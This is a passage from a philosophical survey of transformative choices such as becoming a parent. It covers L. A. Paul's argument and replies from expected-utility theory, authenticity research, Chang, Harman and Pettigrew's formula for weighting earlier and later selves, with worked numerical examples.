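A simpler reply is to treat ignorance of one's own future values like any other uncertainty. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* reformulates decision theory to meet Paul's challenge. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose the woman talks to many parents who resemble her and estimates a 0.7 chance that having a child would be worth 10 to her and a 0.3 chance that it would be worth minus 5. Staying as she is would be worth 4. The expected utility of having a child is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is more than 4, so she should have one.

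She doesn't have to imagine being a parent or make exact estimates. The two options are equally good when the chance of the better outcome is 0.6, so her choice is the same at any higher chance. A statistician's blog post, *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), defends this way of learning about the future. People are alike in many respects, so someone can learn a lot about how her life might go by observing older people or reading research on happiness.

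Paul's first objection is that the values of 10 and minus 5 come from other people's lives, and everyone with the same statistics gets the same advice, whatever they feel about children. In many of the surveys that Paul cites, parents with children at home were less satisfied with life on average than other people, though some results were more favourable, especially for fathers.

If the evidence put the chance of the good outcome at 0.4, having a child would be worth only 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1. On these figures, Paul's imagined Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, should stay childless. If the evidence pointed the other way, Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother, should have a child. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because they ignore the women's own feelings about having a child.

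A defender of the calculation can say that Sally's feelings are part of the evidence. People who have always wanted children may do better as parents than people who have not, in which case her chance is higher than 0.4. Villiger has proposed a similar method, which combines testimony with reflection on one's past and present desires. Paul wrote in 2015 that nobody had good enough evidence to tell individuals whether they were likely to be among the lucky parents. Better research could improve the evidence, but she suspects it would still not be enough, because a person may have to become a parent to learn which group she belongs to.

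Sarah Moss supports Paul by asking what someone must know before relying on a figure such as 0.7. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman unsure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance of finding the experience miraculous is 50 per cent. Parents may also belong to groups that differ in ways nobody has identified.

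Suppose one person in five has an unnoticed trait that cuts the chance of enjoying parenthood to 0.1, while everyone else has a chance of 0.85. The average is still 0.7. But having a child has an expected utility of −3.5 for people with the trait and 7.75 for everyone else, so the right choice depends on whether the woman has the trait. Moss is right that she does not know her chance is 0.7, but if she has no idea whether she has the trait, her best estimate of the expected utility is still 5.5. Expected utility theory requires only probabilities that fit her evidence, so Moss's argument supports Paul's view only if a rational choice requires knowledge.

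### Choosing authentically

Paul's second objection is that relying on other people's reports is not an authentic way to choose. She thinks a person must assign a value to the outcome herself, by imagining what it would be like to live it. Villiger explains that, on this view, even if a woman miraculously learned exactly how much she would value being a parent, her choice would not be authentic unless she had imagined being one.

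He also notes that Paul concedes that testimony can sometimes make a choice rational. So a woman who has a child because 5.5 is more than 4 may have done nothing irrational. Paul still objects that she has deferred to other people's experience in deciding what kind of life she will lead.

Whether this is a serious complaint depends on why imagining the outcome should matter so much. Paul's best answer concerns trade-offs. She describes a man blind from birth who is considering an operation that would let him see. He gets around well using his hearing and his sense of his body's position, and he would lose much of this skill if he gained sight. Even if an expert tells him that green will be his favourite colour, or that he will be happier overall, he still doesn't know what he would get in return for his skills, so he can't fully understand why the loss would be worth bearing.

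This explains why it is valuable to know what an experience is like, but it doesn't show that choosing without this knowledge is inauthentic. A man who has always trusted good evidence over his own imagination might be more himself if he followed the expert's advice. Paul herself makes an exception for cases in which science can predict the outcome very accurately. For example, someone who has never tried heroin can authentically refuse it because of what research shows about its long-term effects. If strong evidence can replace imagination here, Paul needs to explain why moderately strong evidence can't at least partly replace it elsewhere. According to Villiger, nobody has satisfactorily explained what authenticity means. Paul proposes that people choose based on whether they want to discover the new life.

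### The mystery box and terrible alternatives

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa challenge the claim that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't know its value. In their example, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. A person who has never looked has no idea what the experience is like, yet it seems rational for her to look.

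In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Paul replies that such a person is choosing the experience for its value, not for what it is like. That is true, but Paul thereby concedes what the example was meant to show, that someone can know an experience's value without knowing what it is like. The better response is that parenthood differs from the box, which everyone enjoys and can look into without giving anything up. Parents disagree about parenthood and give up a great deal for it. But mixed reports are a reason to use probabilities, as in the calculation above, not to think that the value is unknowable.

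Rachel McKinnon considers choices in which the alternative to an unknown experience is terrible. Many trans people suffer from severe depression and are at risk of suicide before gender transition. Such a person may not know what life after transition will be like, but she knows that her present life is unbearable. If staying as she is were worth −8, she should prefer an option that would be worth either 10 or −5, whatever the probabilities, because both outcomes are better.

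McKinnon's reply works only if there is some limit on how bad the unknown outcome could be, because a bad situation can still get worse. Other people's reports may well provide that limit. The reply also covers only some of the choices that interest Paul. The prospective parent and the blind man both have good lives already, so they can't decide simply by ruling out the status quo.

### Similar experiences and better imaginations

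Other critics deny that first-time parents are as ignorant as Mary. Elizabeth Harman points out that some people have helped to bring up a much younger brother or sister, or have watched a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy thinks that babysitting or raising a cat can also teach people something about what having a child is like. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, by Nathaniel Sharadin, begins with facts everybody knows, such as the fact that new parents tend to be short of sleep and money. Graduate students already know what it is like to be short of both.

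Paul accepts that babysitting teaches people how to hold a baby or change a nappy. But she thinks caring for one's own child is different in kind, partly because of the hormonal changes that pregnancy, birth and early care cause in parents. In reply to Harman, she says that someone who brought up a sibling may already have known what being a parent is like. If so, having a child was not transformative for that person, because the transformation had happened earlier.

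This protects Paul's claim that nobody can foresee a transformative experience, but it makes it harder to tell which experiences are transformative. A prospective parent cannot conclude from the claim alone that she does not know what parenthood would be like. She first has to find out whether her own past resembles parenthood closely enough for her to foresee it, which will differ from person to person. The statistician's post adds that many decisions about children concern a second or third child, when the parents already know what having one is like, though Paul's argument was always about the first.

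Amy Kind thinks that imaginable and unimaginable experiences differ only in degree. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time. Someone with a good enough imagination could work up from there, adding the nights, the years and the attachment, until she had a fair idea of parenthood. Nomy Arpaly similarly attributes failures to imagine an experience to poor imagination rather than to the lack of a special kind of knowledge. People overlook details, as when they imagine a giraffe drinking coffee and fail to notice that the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. They can also be overconfident. A depressed person's family may refuse to believe what she tells them because they are sure they can imagine how she feels.

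Paul agrees that people can train their imaginations, but doubts that they can improve them much. She gives the example of telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what it was like to fight there because you have seen a graphic film about the war. The veteran would rightly object. But someone deciding whether to enlist may not need to know everything the veteran knows. If the film gives her a roughly accurate idea of how bad combat would be for her, she has the approximate value that Paul's first premise requires. Kind's approach is less convincing for the blind man, who has no visual experience to build on.

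According to Villiger, a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) found that people were no worse at predicting how they would feel about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones. This makes it harder to argue that transformative choices pose a special problem because imagination is unreliable, although it does not show that people predicted well in either case. If the usual amount of error is tolerable when someone chooses a holiday, Paul's critics can ask why it rules out a rational decision about having a child.

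### Experiments on unfamiliar options

Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) try to show how people can make informed decisions about unfamiliar things. They imagine a shopper who has eaten green, red and purple grapes and sees a yellow one for the first time. Their computer model sorts foods into nested categories, such as grapes within fruit, and assumes that taste varies less than colour within a category. Given data on green grapes and green broccoli, the model predicted that the yellow grape would taste like a green grape and be about as enjoyable. The model can also represent people who like novelty itself and might try a durian for that reason.

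The grape result comes from a simulation with no participants. It supports Krishnamurthy's idea that people can reason from similar cases, but it can't show how similar parenthood is to anything a childless person has done. Zimmerman and Ullman accept that their model would work poorly for a choice such as exchanging one sense for another.

In their experiments with people, they studied a different question, whether people would choose to change what they enjoy. Participants recruited online imagined two doors, one with a mildly painful five-minute electric shock behind it and the other with a puppy to pet for five minutes. In the first experiment, a button would make petting the puppy even more pleasant for them, and 71 per cent said they would press it. In the second, the button would make the shock more pleasant for them than petting the puppy, and only 31 of 64 said they would press it.

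If the participants had cared only about how much they would enjoy the next five minutes, they should have been about as willing to press the second button as the first. Some seem to have judged the shock by their present tastes, although those tastes would have changed by the time they felt it. In another experiment, participants could give up some intelligence to become happier, or some happiness to become more intelligent. About half chose to stay as they were.

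These answers don't show whether Paul is right that people cannot value what they cannot imagine. The participants already had some idea of what shocks and puppies are like, and the researchers told them how pleasant each would be after they pressed the button. The effects of the button also wore off after five minutes, unlike those of having a child.

### Gut feeling and authenticity

In *Deciding to be authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) studied when people think a choice should come from the gut. In their first experiment, 654 American adults each read about a decision in one of twelve areas, in which their gut feeling favoured one option and careful analysis the other. In the romance version, the reader has met two people, Alex and Taylor, at a café and feels sure Alex is the better match. After listing criteria with a relationship counsellor, the reader calculates a match of 35 per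 cent for Alex and 65 per cent for Taylor.

Participants thought that people should rely on intuition much more in romance than in investment. They could not have been favouring intuition merely to save effort, because the people in every story had already done the careful analysis. In the third experiment, 631 people compared two women whose intuition and analysis agreed, but one relied on intuition for her final decision and the other on analysis. Participants judged the woman who relied on intuition to be more authentic when choosing a partner, but not when choosing an investment.

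The last two experiments tested whether a concern for authenticity causes these judgments. In one, 177 participants read that a man named Alex thought it either extremely important or not important at all that a decision reflect his true self. When it was important to him, they were more likely to say he should rely on intuition and less likely to say he should follow an expert's recommendation. They did not think he should deliberate any less. The other experiment, with 526 people, produced a similar pattern when the story specified what the decision was about.

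The results may help explain why many people feel that something is missing when a woman chooses to have a child because 5.5 is more than 4. They don't show that anything is missing, since people can be wrong about which ways of choosing are authentic and how much authenticity matters. The participants were also all in the United States, and they judged short stories rather than making their own decisions.

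They also understood authenticity somewhat differently from Paul. They associated it with gut feeling, whereas Paul distinguishes a gut-level rejection of expert advice from an informed rejection of a particular kind of life, and counts only the second as authentic. Nor is a preference for intuition evidence that it works better. *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* reports on 380 users of a quiz app who made 21,739 judgments about people in short videos. The users preferred to judge intuitively but were no more accurate when they did. Judging a stranger differs from predicting one's own life as a parent, but in both cases someone can feel confident without being right.

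Psychologists have also begun to study how people make such major decisions. In an interview, Shahar Hechtlinger of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives two reasons why expected utility fits such decisions badly: the future is uncertain, and what matters to a person can change over time. The reply with numbers handles the first reason fairly well but helps less with the second, because the woman would value having a child at 10 only after she became a parent. By her present standards, the same life might be worth much less.

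## Choosing to become someone with different values

Even if the prospective parent could know exactly what having a child would be like, so that Paul's argument from ignorance no longer applied, she might still not know what to do. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs, and he didn't want to become like them. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, as he had predicted, but he was happy and seems to have approved of the person he had become.

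Suppose a man is deciding whether to have a child. By his current values, a childless life is worth 8 to him and life as a boring father is worth 3. By the values he would have as a father, fatherhood is worth 9 and childlessness 2. So he should stay childless by his current values but have the child by his later ones. He needs a standard for choosing between the two sets of values, but his current standards belong to the first set and those he would acquire belong to the second. He also can't decide by comparing the 9 with the 8, because the two numbers may not be on the same scale. This is a problem for anyone who, like Pettigrew, wants to combine the two rankings.

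*Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) argues that decision theory can cope with this. The man should go by his present preferences, after taking into account what he expects to prefer later. Learning that he would be a happy father might make him keener to become one, or it might put him off if he hates self-deception and suspects that happy fathers are fooling themselves. Many people probably do decide this way. But the method gives his present values final authority only because he happens to have them now. That invites Forrester's objection that judging by earlier desires would condemn most of growing up.

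### Big decisions and small steps

Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not at subatomic or cosmic scales. Decision theory can't settle very small decisions, such as which of two identical cans of soup to buy, because the shopper doesn't prefer either can. It is also hard to apply to very big decisions, because they change the preferences that the theory starts from.

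Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for a big decision, one that changes the core of who a person is and that they cannot take back. The person makes it knowing this, and the option they turned down stays on their mind afterwards. She thinks the person can only make a leap of faith, because their old and new values conflict.

An early outline, Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, contrasts opting with converting and drifting. A convert holds a new conviction so strongly that there seems to be nothing to decide. Someone who drifts may change just as much, but through a series of small steps, without facing the decision as a whole. The boring father opted. Helen, the teacher who joined a trading firm to pay off a debt, drifted into judging a life by what a person achieves, without ever deciding to change her values when she took the job.

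Ullmann-Margalit holds that people who cannot choose rationally can still act reasonably by making a less sharp break with their old life and keeping a way back. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a couple considering marriage might first move in together. This is good advice when an intermediate step is possible, but people cannot have a child on a trial basis.

Small steps can also change the person who is judging them. Helen could have gone back to teaching at any time during her three years at the firm, but by the third year she no longer wanted to, so the option of returning no longer protected what she used to care about. Anyone who follows the cautious method therefore risks drifting away from their old values. Helen could have decided in advance what would make her turn back, and asked a friend to hold her to it, but that would again have given her old values final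 authority.

### Discovery, aspiration and commitment

Paul proposes that the person ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become, whether or not it turns out to be better. This seems to avoid the conflict, because her curiosity is part of her present values and the change will satisfy it even if she dislikes what she finds.

Curiosity doesn't help someone choose between a convent and the army, however, since she would discover a new self either way. Having a child out of curiosity also seems to disregard the child. The encyclopedia suggests that Paul could reply that this is a moral objection, and that it applies equally to people who have children for their own happiness. That reply is fair, but it doesn't make curiosity a better reason. Chang adds that it is odd to treat deciding whether to have a child as deciding whether to acquire some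 knowledge.

Villiger reports another difficulty, which comes from Paul's own argument. If the unknown experience of parenthood can outweigh any known benefit, it might also outweigh the value of finding out what parenthood is like, and Paul has not explained why it couldn't.

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes becoming someone with different values as a long process, which she calls aspiration, rather than a single decision. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur cannot yet taste what connoisseurs taste. She has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of a value that she hopes to understand fully later. She can admit that she doesn't yet appreciate wine without acting blindly, because she understands a little more with each bottle and can always stop. Callard thinks that becoming a parent is often similar, since people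 read, talk and worry about it for years, and the decision to go ahead is only one part of that longer change.

Sudden changes fit the account less well. A woman who never wanted children and learns that she is pregnant has had no time to aspire to a mother's values. Callard could say that she may still grow into motherhood over the following years, but that comes too late to help her decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The boring father is also a problem for the account. He had time to aspire to a father's values but didn't, because he thought they were dull. Aspiration helps people whose present values already lean towards the new ones, which means that their old and new values never conflicted completely.

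Chang's own proposal begins with a claim about hard choices, that for many people having a child and staying childless are "on a par", so neither is better and they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But for many people, the offer of a part-time nanny plainly wouldn't make having a child better than staying childless.

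When a person's existing reasons leave two options on a par, Chang holds that she can create a new reason by committing herself to one of them. She might put herself behind the idea of forming a bond with a child, for example. She then has most reason to have one, and the commitment has already changed who she is before any child arrives. If she has a child because all her friends are having them, or because she is afraid of regretting it on her deathbed, Chang says that she has merely drifted. (Chang uses the word more broadly than Ullmann-Margalit does.)

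If choosing something could create a reason to choose it, people could apparently justify anything. Chang mentions the philosopher Jerry Cohen's example of a Mafioso who gives himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps by deciding to do it. She avoids this result by letting commitments settle a choice only when the other reasons have left it open. This rules out the Mafioso's reason, but her view still assumes that an act of will can create reasons, which many philosophers deny. They would say that the woman has made up her mind but had no more reason to go one way than the other.

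The proposal also applies only if the options are on a par. They weren't for the man who feared becoming boring, at least by his old values, which ranked childlessness far higher. Chang can answer that the objective merits of the two lives count alongside his preferences. But then the appeal to objective merits resolves the conflict between his old and new values far enough to put the two lives on a par, and commitment only settles the choice that remains.

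### "I'll be glad I did it"

Someone deciding whether to make such a change may look ahead and think, "I'll be glad I did it." Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this is a good argument. One evening she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realizes that she'll be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should work, which seems sensible. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way, since she would love the child and never wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

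Harman denies that love would have clouded the girl's judgment and made her later gladness a mistake. The young mother can see that things would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists.

Another reply is that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits and has a son called Tommy in her twenties, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy would not exist. This reply shows that the argument contains a mistake but doesn't identify it. It is also compatible with both choices being reasonable, a conclusion Harman rejects. Harman also argues that people should not simply choose whatever would make them gladder, using the example of Mary, who has four children and a career and is only just managing. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. But Mary would be passionately glad to have the child, whereas if she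 decided against it, she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent.

Harman's explanation is that what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. The young mother's preference rests on her attachment to a particular child. Before she conceives, that child doesn't exist, so the preference would not yet be reasonable. Beliefs may work differently. If someone knows she will believe something tomorrow on better evidence, she arguably has reason to believe it today, because the truth will be the same on both days. Gladness about the paper is good evidence because it would come from the fact that working is already the better way to spend the evening.

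Whether later gladness gives someone a reason to choose now therefore depends on what the gladness would be about. The man who feared becoming boring might end up glad that his daughter exists, or glad that his weekends are no longer lonely. The first kind of gladness gives him no reason to have a child now, but the second does if he is lonely now.

Surveys of parents run into the same problem. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what others say about the value of parenthood. She then considers the objection that parents may instead be reporting how glad they are that their own children exist. If so, a childless woman would learn very little by asking parents whether they would do it again, and more by asking how tired, lonely or absorbed they are in an ordinary week.

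### Contentment after adaptation

*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) retells the story of an old clown from the Fratellini circus family, who explained on French television that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The clown had made his life in the circus and was grateful. His gratitude may even be reasonable, since he could hardly identify with the man he would have been otherwise, but it doesn't justify what his father did. Harman lists this as another case in which gladness is no guide to what someone should have done.

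Howard thinks parents should consider how a child would feel in every relevant future, not just the one they have in mind. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the boy would very probably have grown up glad of that. If he would be glad either way, his gladness is no reason to prefer one choice over the other. The father still has to answer for the pain and the injury.

So a critic of adaptive preferences doesn't have to call contented people deluded. A woman who left school at twelve to keep house may be glad at forty that she did, because otherwise she would never have had her children. She isn't making a mistake, but her gladness is no argument for taking her daughter out of school. If she were glad because the teachers at her school beat her, her reason would already have existed when she was twelve.

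Harman applies the same analysis to deafness. Deaf adults can reasonably be glad that nobody gave them cochlear implants as babies, but it doesn't follow that parents should refuse implants for a deaf baby today. Harman also believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which Howard disputes, but her objection to the inference doesn't depend on that belief. The objection also doesn't discredit what deaf people say about their daily lives, which is better evidence for Barnes's mere-difference view than their gladness is.

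### Changes that nobody chose

Nearly all the people discussed so far had time to think and a real chance to refuse. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, object that people do not choose many of the experiences that change them most, such as serious illness, violence or forced migration. Even parenthood is less of a choice than philosophers' examples suggest. A couple can decide only to try for a child, and many millions of women have had no say at all.

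Carel and Kidd quote Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz and later wrote that "in its totality this past has made me richer and surer." Harman's analysis explains how he could reasonably believe this even though nobody could have had reason to choose what he went through.

They also describe a patient with end-stage heart disease who joins the waiting list for a transplant. The operation might kill her, and recovery is long and painful. Because the only alternative is death, they deny that she has a genuine choice. That claim seems too strong, since she can refuse and her surgeon needs her consent. But they are right that she can't put the decision off, and she can't try the new life in small steps or aspire to it for years.

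Advice about choosing comes too late for someone whose values illness has already changed. A patient who used to live for her career may now care mostly about quiet mornings with friends. She can still ask whether illness taught her the value of those mornings or she has only stopped wanting what she can no longer do, which is what Elster would ask about the fox.

Transformation can also be slow. Carel and Kidd imagine a white person living in a non-white neighbourhood, who sees officials dismiss her neighbours and police treat teenagers roughly. No single incident changes her, but over time she comes to see racism where she had seen isolated mishaps. Carel and Kidd count everyday experiences as transformative if they add up to a large enough change. This fits how most people change, but it makes the term so broad that it covers much of growing up.

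Hawkins (2019) sets a clearer threshold in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*. A change is radical if it alters several of a person's core values, or something deeper such as her personality, whether it happens quickly or slowly. Helen may well have passed that threshold during her three years at the firm, although she never had to decide on a particular day whether to pass it.

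## Weighing the preferences of earlier and later selves

The man who feared becoming a boring father could decide by the values he had or by the values he would acquire, but it seemed wrong to rely on either set alone. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the man should give some weight to both. Pettigrew had himself been trying for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, and had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with their friends.

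Pettigrew rejects three simpler answers. The first is that people should choose whatever will later give them what they most value at that time, which neglects what they value now. The second is that their preferences about what to prefer should decide, which gives those preferences a veto over everything else they care about. The third is that one set of values is objectively correct, which he finds implausibly strong.

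### The formula

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. A self is the person at a particular time, with the values she has then. The present self decides on behalf of the group by choosing the option with the highest score:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ α(s, i) × U(s, i)

- a is an option, and V(a) is its score.
- s is a state, meaning one complete way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop.
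- P(s | a) is the probability that the present self gives to s, supposing that she chooses a.
- i is a time in her life, so each i picks out one self.
- U(s, i) is how much her self at time i in state s values what happens in s.
- α(s, i) is the weight of that self. Weights lie between 0 and 1, and in each state they add up to 1.
- Σ means "add up", first over the selves in a state and then over the states.

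This is ordinary expected utility, except that a weighted average of all her selves' utilities replaces the present self's utility. The probabilities still come from the present self alone. Pettigrew argues that her other selves could complain if she used only her own values, but not if she used only her own probabilities, because every self wants accurate beliefs and those probabilities are the best estimates she has.

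Pettigrew also argues for taking a weighted average rather than combining the numbers in some other way. The group's numbers should be no further than necessary from those of its members. If they are not a weighted average, some other set of numbers is closer to every member at once. The argument relies on measuring disagreement like the straight-line distance between two points, a choice he defends separately.

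### A choice between two jobs

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. Given her current values, conservation would suit her and police work would frustrate her, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more and stop finding the work frustrating.

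Suppose for now that she is certain how each choice would turn out, and that only her present self and one later self count. With invented numbers, and with w as the weight on her present self, the scores are:

| Option | Present self | Later self | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation (her values stay the same) | 6 | 6 | 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6 |
| Police (her values change) | 2 | 9 | 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w |

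Joining the police scores higher than conservation when 9 − 7w is greater than 6, which means w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If she weights the two selves equally, joining the police scores 5.5, so she should choose conservation.

If there is a 20 per cent chance that her values never adjust and she remains a frustrated officer, which is worth 2 to both selves, the police score 0.8 × (9 − 7w) + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 − 5.6w. The police are then the higher-scoring option only if w is below 2/7.

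Doubling all the police officer's numbers, so that her 9 becomes 18, changes none of her choices, because those depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between her numbers. But joining the police now scores 2w + 18(1 − w) = 18 − 16w, which is more than 6 whenever w is below 3/4. With equal weights, joining scores 10, so the advice reverses and she should join, although neither self has changed. Aneri therefore can't use the formula until she can say how strongly the officer values things compared with how strongly she values them now.

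### Putting two selves on one scale

Pettigrew thinks there is a fact about this. For him, utility measures how strongly a person desires something, which shows in how disappointed she is when she misses out and how much she would risk to get it. He quotes Harsanyi's example of someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government because it has barred him from university.

We can place a single self's desires on a scale by looking at the risks she is willing to take. We assign 0 to Aneri's worst outcome and 100 to her best. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed job and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the job is worth 60. But the 0 and the 100 were arbitrary, so this doesn't show how the officer's scale compares with her present one.

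Pettigrew argues against comparing selves by giving each the same number for its worst outcome and the same number for its best. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrifying ways for life to go. Each becomes the new bottom of his scale and pushes his other outcomes up, so lemon ice cream becomes worth more to him just because he has imagined something terrible. Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining being each of them. Aneri would then have to imagine being the officer, with the officer's values, and Paul denies that people can do this before a transformative experience.

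Pettigrew rejects the alternative of finding something that both of Aneri's selves value equally, such as chocolate ice cream, because utilities belong to whole outcomes. An officer eating chocolate ice cream is still an officer, and she values that more than she used to. Only the difference in value between having chocolate and having vanilla need stay the same. This fixes the size of the officer's units but not her zero point. Adding 5 to all her numbers leaves every gap unchanged, but it turns her 9 into 14 and raises the threshold for joining the police from 3/7 to 2/3. The score for conservation doesn't rise to compensate, because no police officer exists in that outcome.

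Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares a change in how much someone values one thing over time with the gap between how much they value two things at one time. Suppose that by Aneri's present values police work is worth 2 and running her own nature reserve would be worth 9. If, once she is a police officer, she can judge that police work has risen in her estimation by as much as that earlier gap, it is then worth 2 + 7 = 9 to her. A similar judgment about a second outcome fixes another point, and two points are enough to fix the unit and the zero of her new scale. The method requires her only to compare differences, not to sense the absolute strength of a desire.

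That demand is more modest, and the officer is better placed to meet it than Aneri, who has to decide before the officer exists. The officer also has to remember the old gap correctly. Pettigrew mentions that some people who suffer a calamity soon rate their well-being about as high as they did before. One explanation is that they have now seen worse possibilities and use the numbers differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul, in a 2022 review of the book, doubts that people can meaningfully compare their selves. As evidence of the difficulty, the encyclopedia cites research on how disabled people judge their own welfare.

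But Aneri may not need much precision. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.2, joining the police comes out better as long as the job would be worth more than 7 to her as an officer, so a rough judgment of that value could be enough. According to the encyclopedia, there is wide agreement that future preferences can matter only if some such comparison is possible.

Describing the outcomes in more detail can also change the result. In another of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. All his selves value being her parent at 2 and not being her parent at 1, so he should adopt. But his later selves would have strong feelings about whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and those feelings would change with their beliefs about her. If he lists the two possibilities separately and weights three selves equally, adopting scores 0, so he should not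 adopt. The short description relies on each later self's own beliefs about Sophie, whereas the longer one uses only his present beliefs. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves ever cares about. This removes the inconsistency, but it is hard to do for someone who doesn't yet know what he will care about.

### Setting the weights

Everything else in Aneri's decision depends on w, and Pettigrew finds almost no rules of rationality that limit it. She isn't required to weight all her selves equally, because her present self might then feel alienated from her own decisions. Following Parfit, he suggests that she might reasonably give more weight to selves she is more closely connected to, because they share her memories and beliefs, share her values, or have made sacrifices that benefit her.

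This approach gives the officer less weight the more her values differ from Aneri's. A large change in values is therefore hard to justify, even when the later self would be much happier with her life. Whether this is good depends on the values involved.

Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) makes this point with Pettigrew's case of Fernando. A pension scheme offers to give a tenth of Fernando's pension to effective charities, and he can't reverse the decision later. He wants to sign up but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. His present self gets more weight because it is closer, so he should sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should bind herself to buying portraits.

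Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give extra weight to her later self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows that, since his list of considerations is open-ended. But then almost any decision fits some reasonable set of weights, so Burri concludes that the theory offers only limited practical guidance, though she doesn't believe any work in decision theory could do much better.

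### Whether past selves count

Pettigrew includes past selves in the formula, though many philosophers would give them no weight. R. M. Hare wanted to drive trains when he was a small boy. He asks whether he should give that ambition any weight if somebody offers him a job as an engine driver when he is eighteen and about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

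Bill is an apparent counterexample to the view that only present and future values count. He is a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. The view implies that he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew doubts that the case is a counterexample, because he thinks Bill still holds his atheist values and fear is tempting him to act against them. To support this, he describes Brenda, an atheist who is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* that she converts, then is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Few people would object to Brenda calling a priest, because her values really have changed.

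Pettigrew prefers an argument from gratitude. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and wanted her to go to university. After her grandmother's death, it seems reasonable for Roshni to give this wish some weight in her decision. Similarly, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, at the expense of time with her friends. Her years of hard work at school won her a university place, but two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to the preferences of her past self. He also argues that people who justly benefit from certain sacrifices by their past selves are obliged to give those selves' preferences some weight. By this standard, the young Hare has little claim, since he presumably gave up nothing to pursue his interest in the railways.

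Unlike Roshni's grandmother, though, Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew answers that none of Blandine's selves changed its mind either. Each earlier self valued music for as long as it existed, and then a different self took its place. This makes the two cases alike only if Blandine's past selves are enough like other people to have claims against her. The same question arises about the earlier wishes of a person with dementia, who can no longer weigh them for herself.

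### One's future self as a third party

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects to Pettigrew's whole approach because it treats a person's future selves as third parties, when they ought to be an integrated part of her. Aneri wanted to know whether to become an officer, but Pettigrew's method would have her estimate that officer's preferences and give them some weight, much as a town council might do for a resident.

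Pettigrew accepts the comparison with a group. In his blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says he should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective" and not as a single unified person. He can also point out that his weights reflect how closely the selves are connected, and that this connection gives Aneri a reason to care about the officer that doesn't apply to a stranger.

His book contains the material for a better reply. He shows that ordinary expected utility is a way of combining the judgments of a group. Someone unsure whether it will rain can imagine one version of herself who knows it will and another who knows it won't. Her expected utility for taking an umbrella is the average of the utilities they assign to it, weighted by the probability of rain. Nobody thinks this requires her to treat these versions of herself as strangers, so averaging over earlier and later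 selves need not require it either.

This answers the objection to the arithmetic but not all of Paul's worry. The two imagined versions share the umbrella owner's values and differ only in what they know, whereas Aneri and the officer differ in what they care about. Aneri may not think of the officer's satisfaction as hers. The philosopher Rebecca Chan, whom the encyclopedia discusses, applies this to Pascal's argument that people should try to believe in God for the sake of infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else in every way that matters to him, that later person's happiness would not benefit him. An unbeliever who thinks this way could still use Pettigrew's formula, but out of generosity rather than self-interest.

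### The easily pleased self

If a later self's satisfaction can outweigh a present self's objections, people seem to have a reason to become easy to please. The fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes, should then try to stop wanting them, and a badly paid worker should try to become content with low wages.

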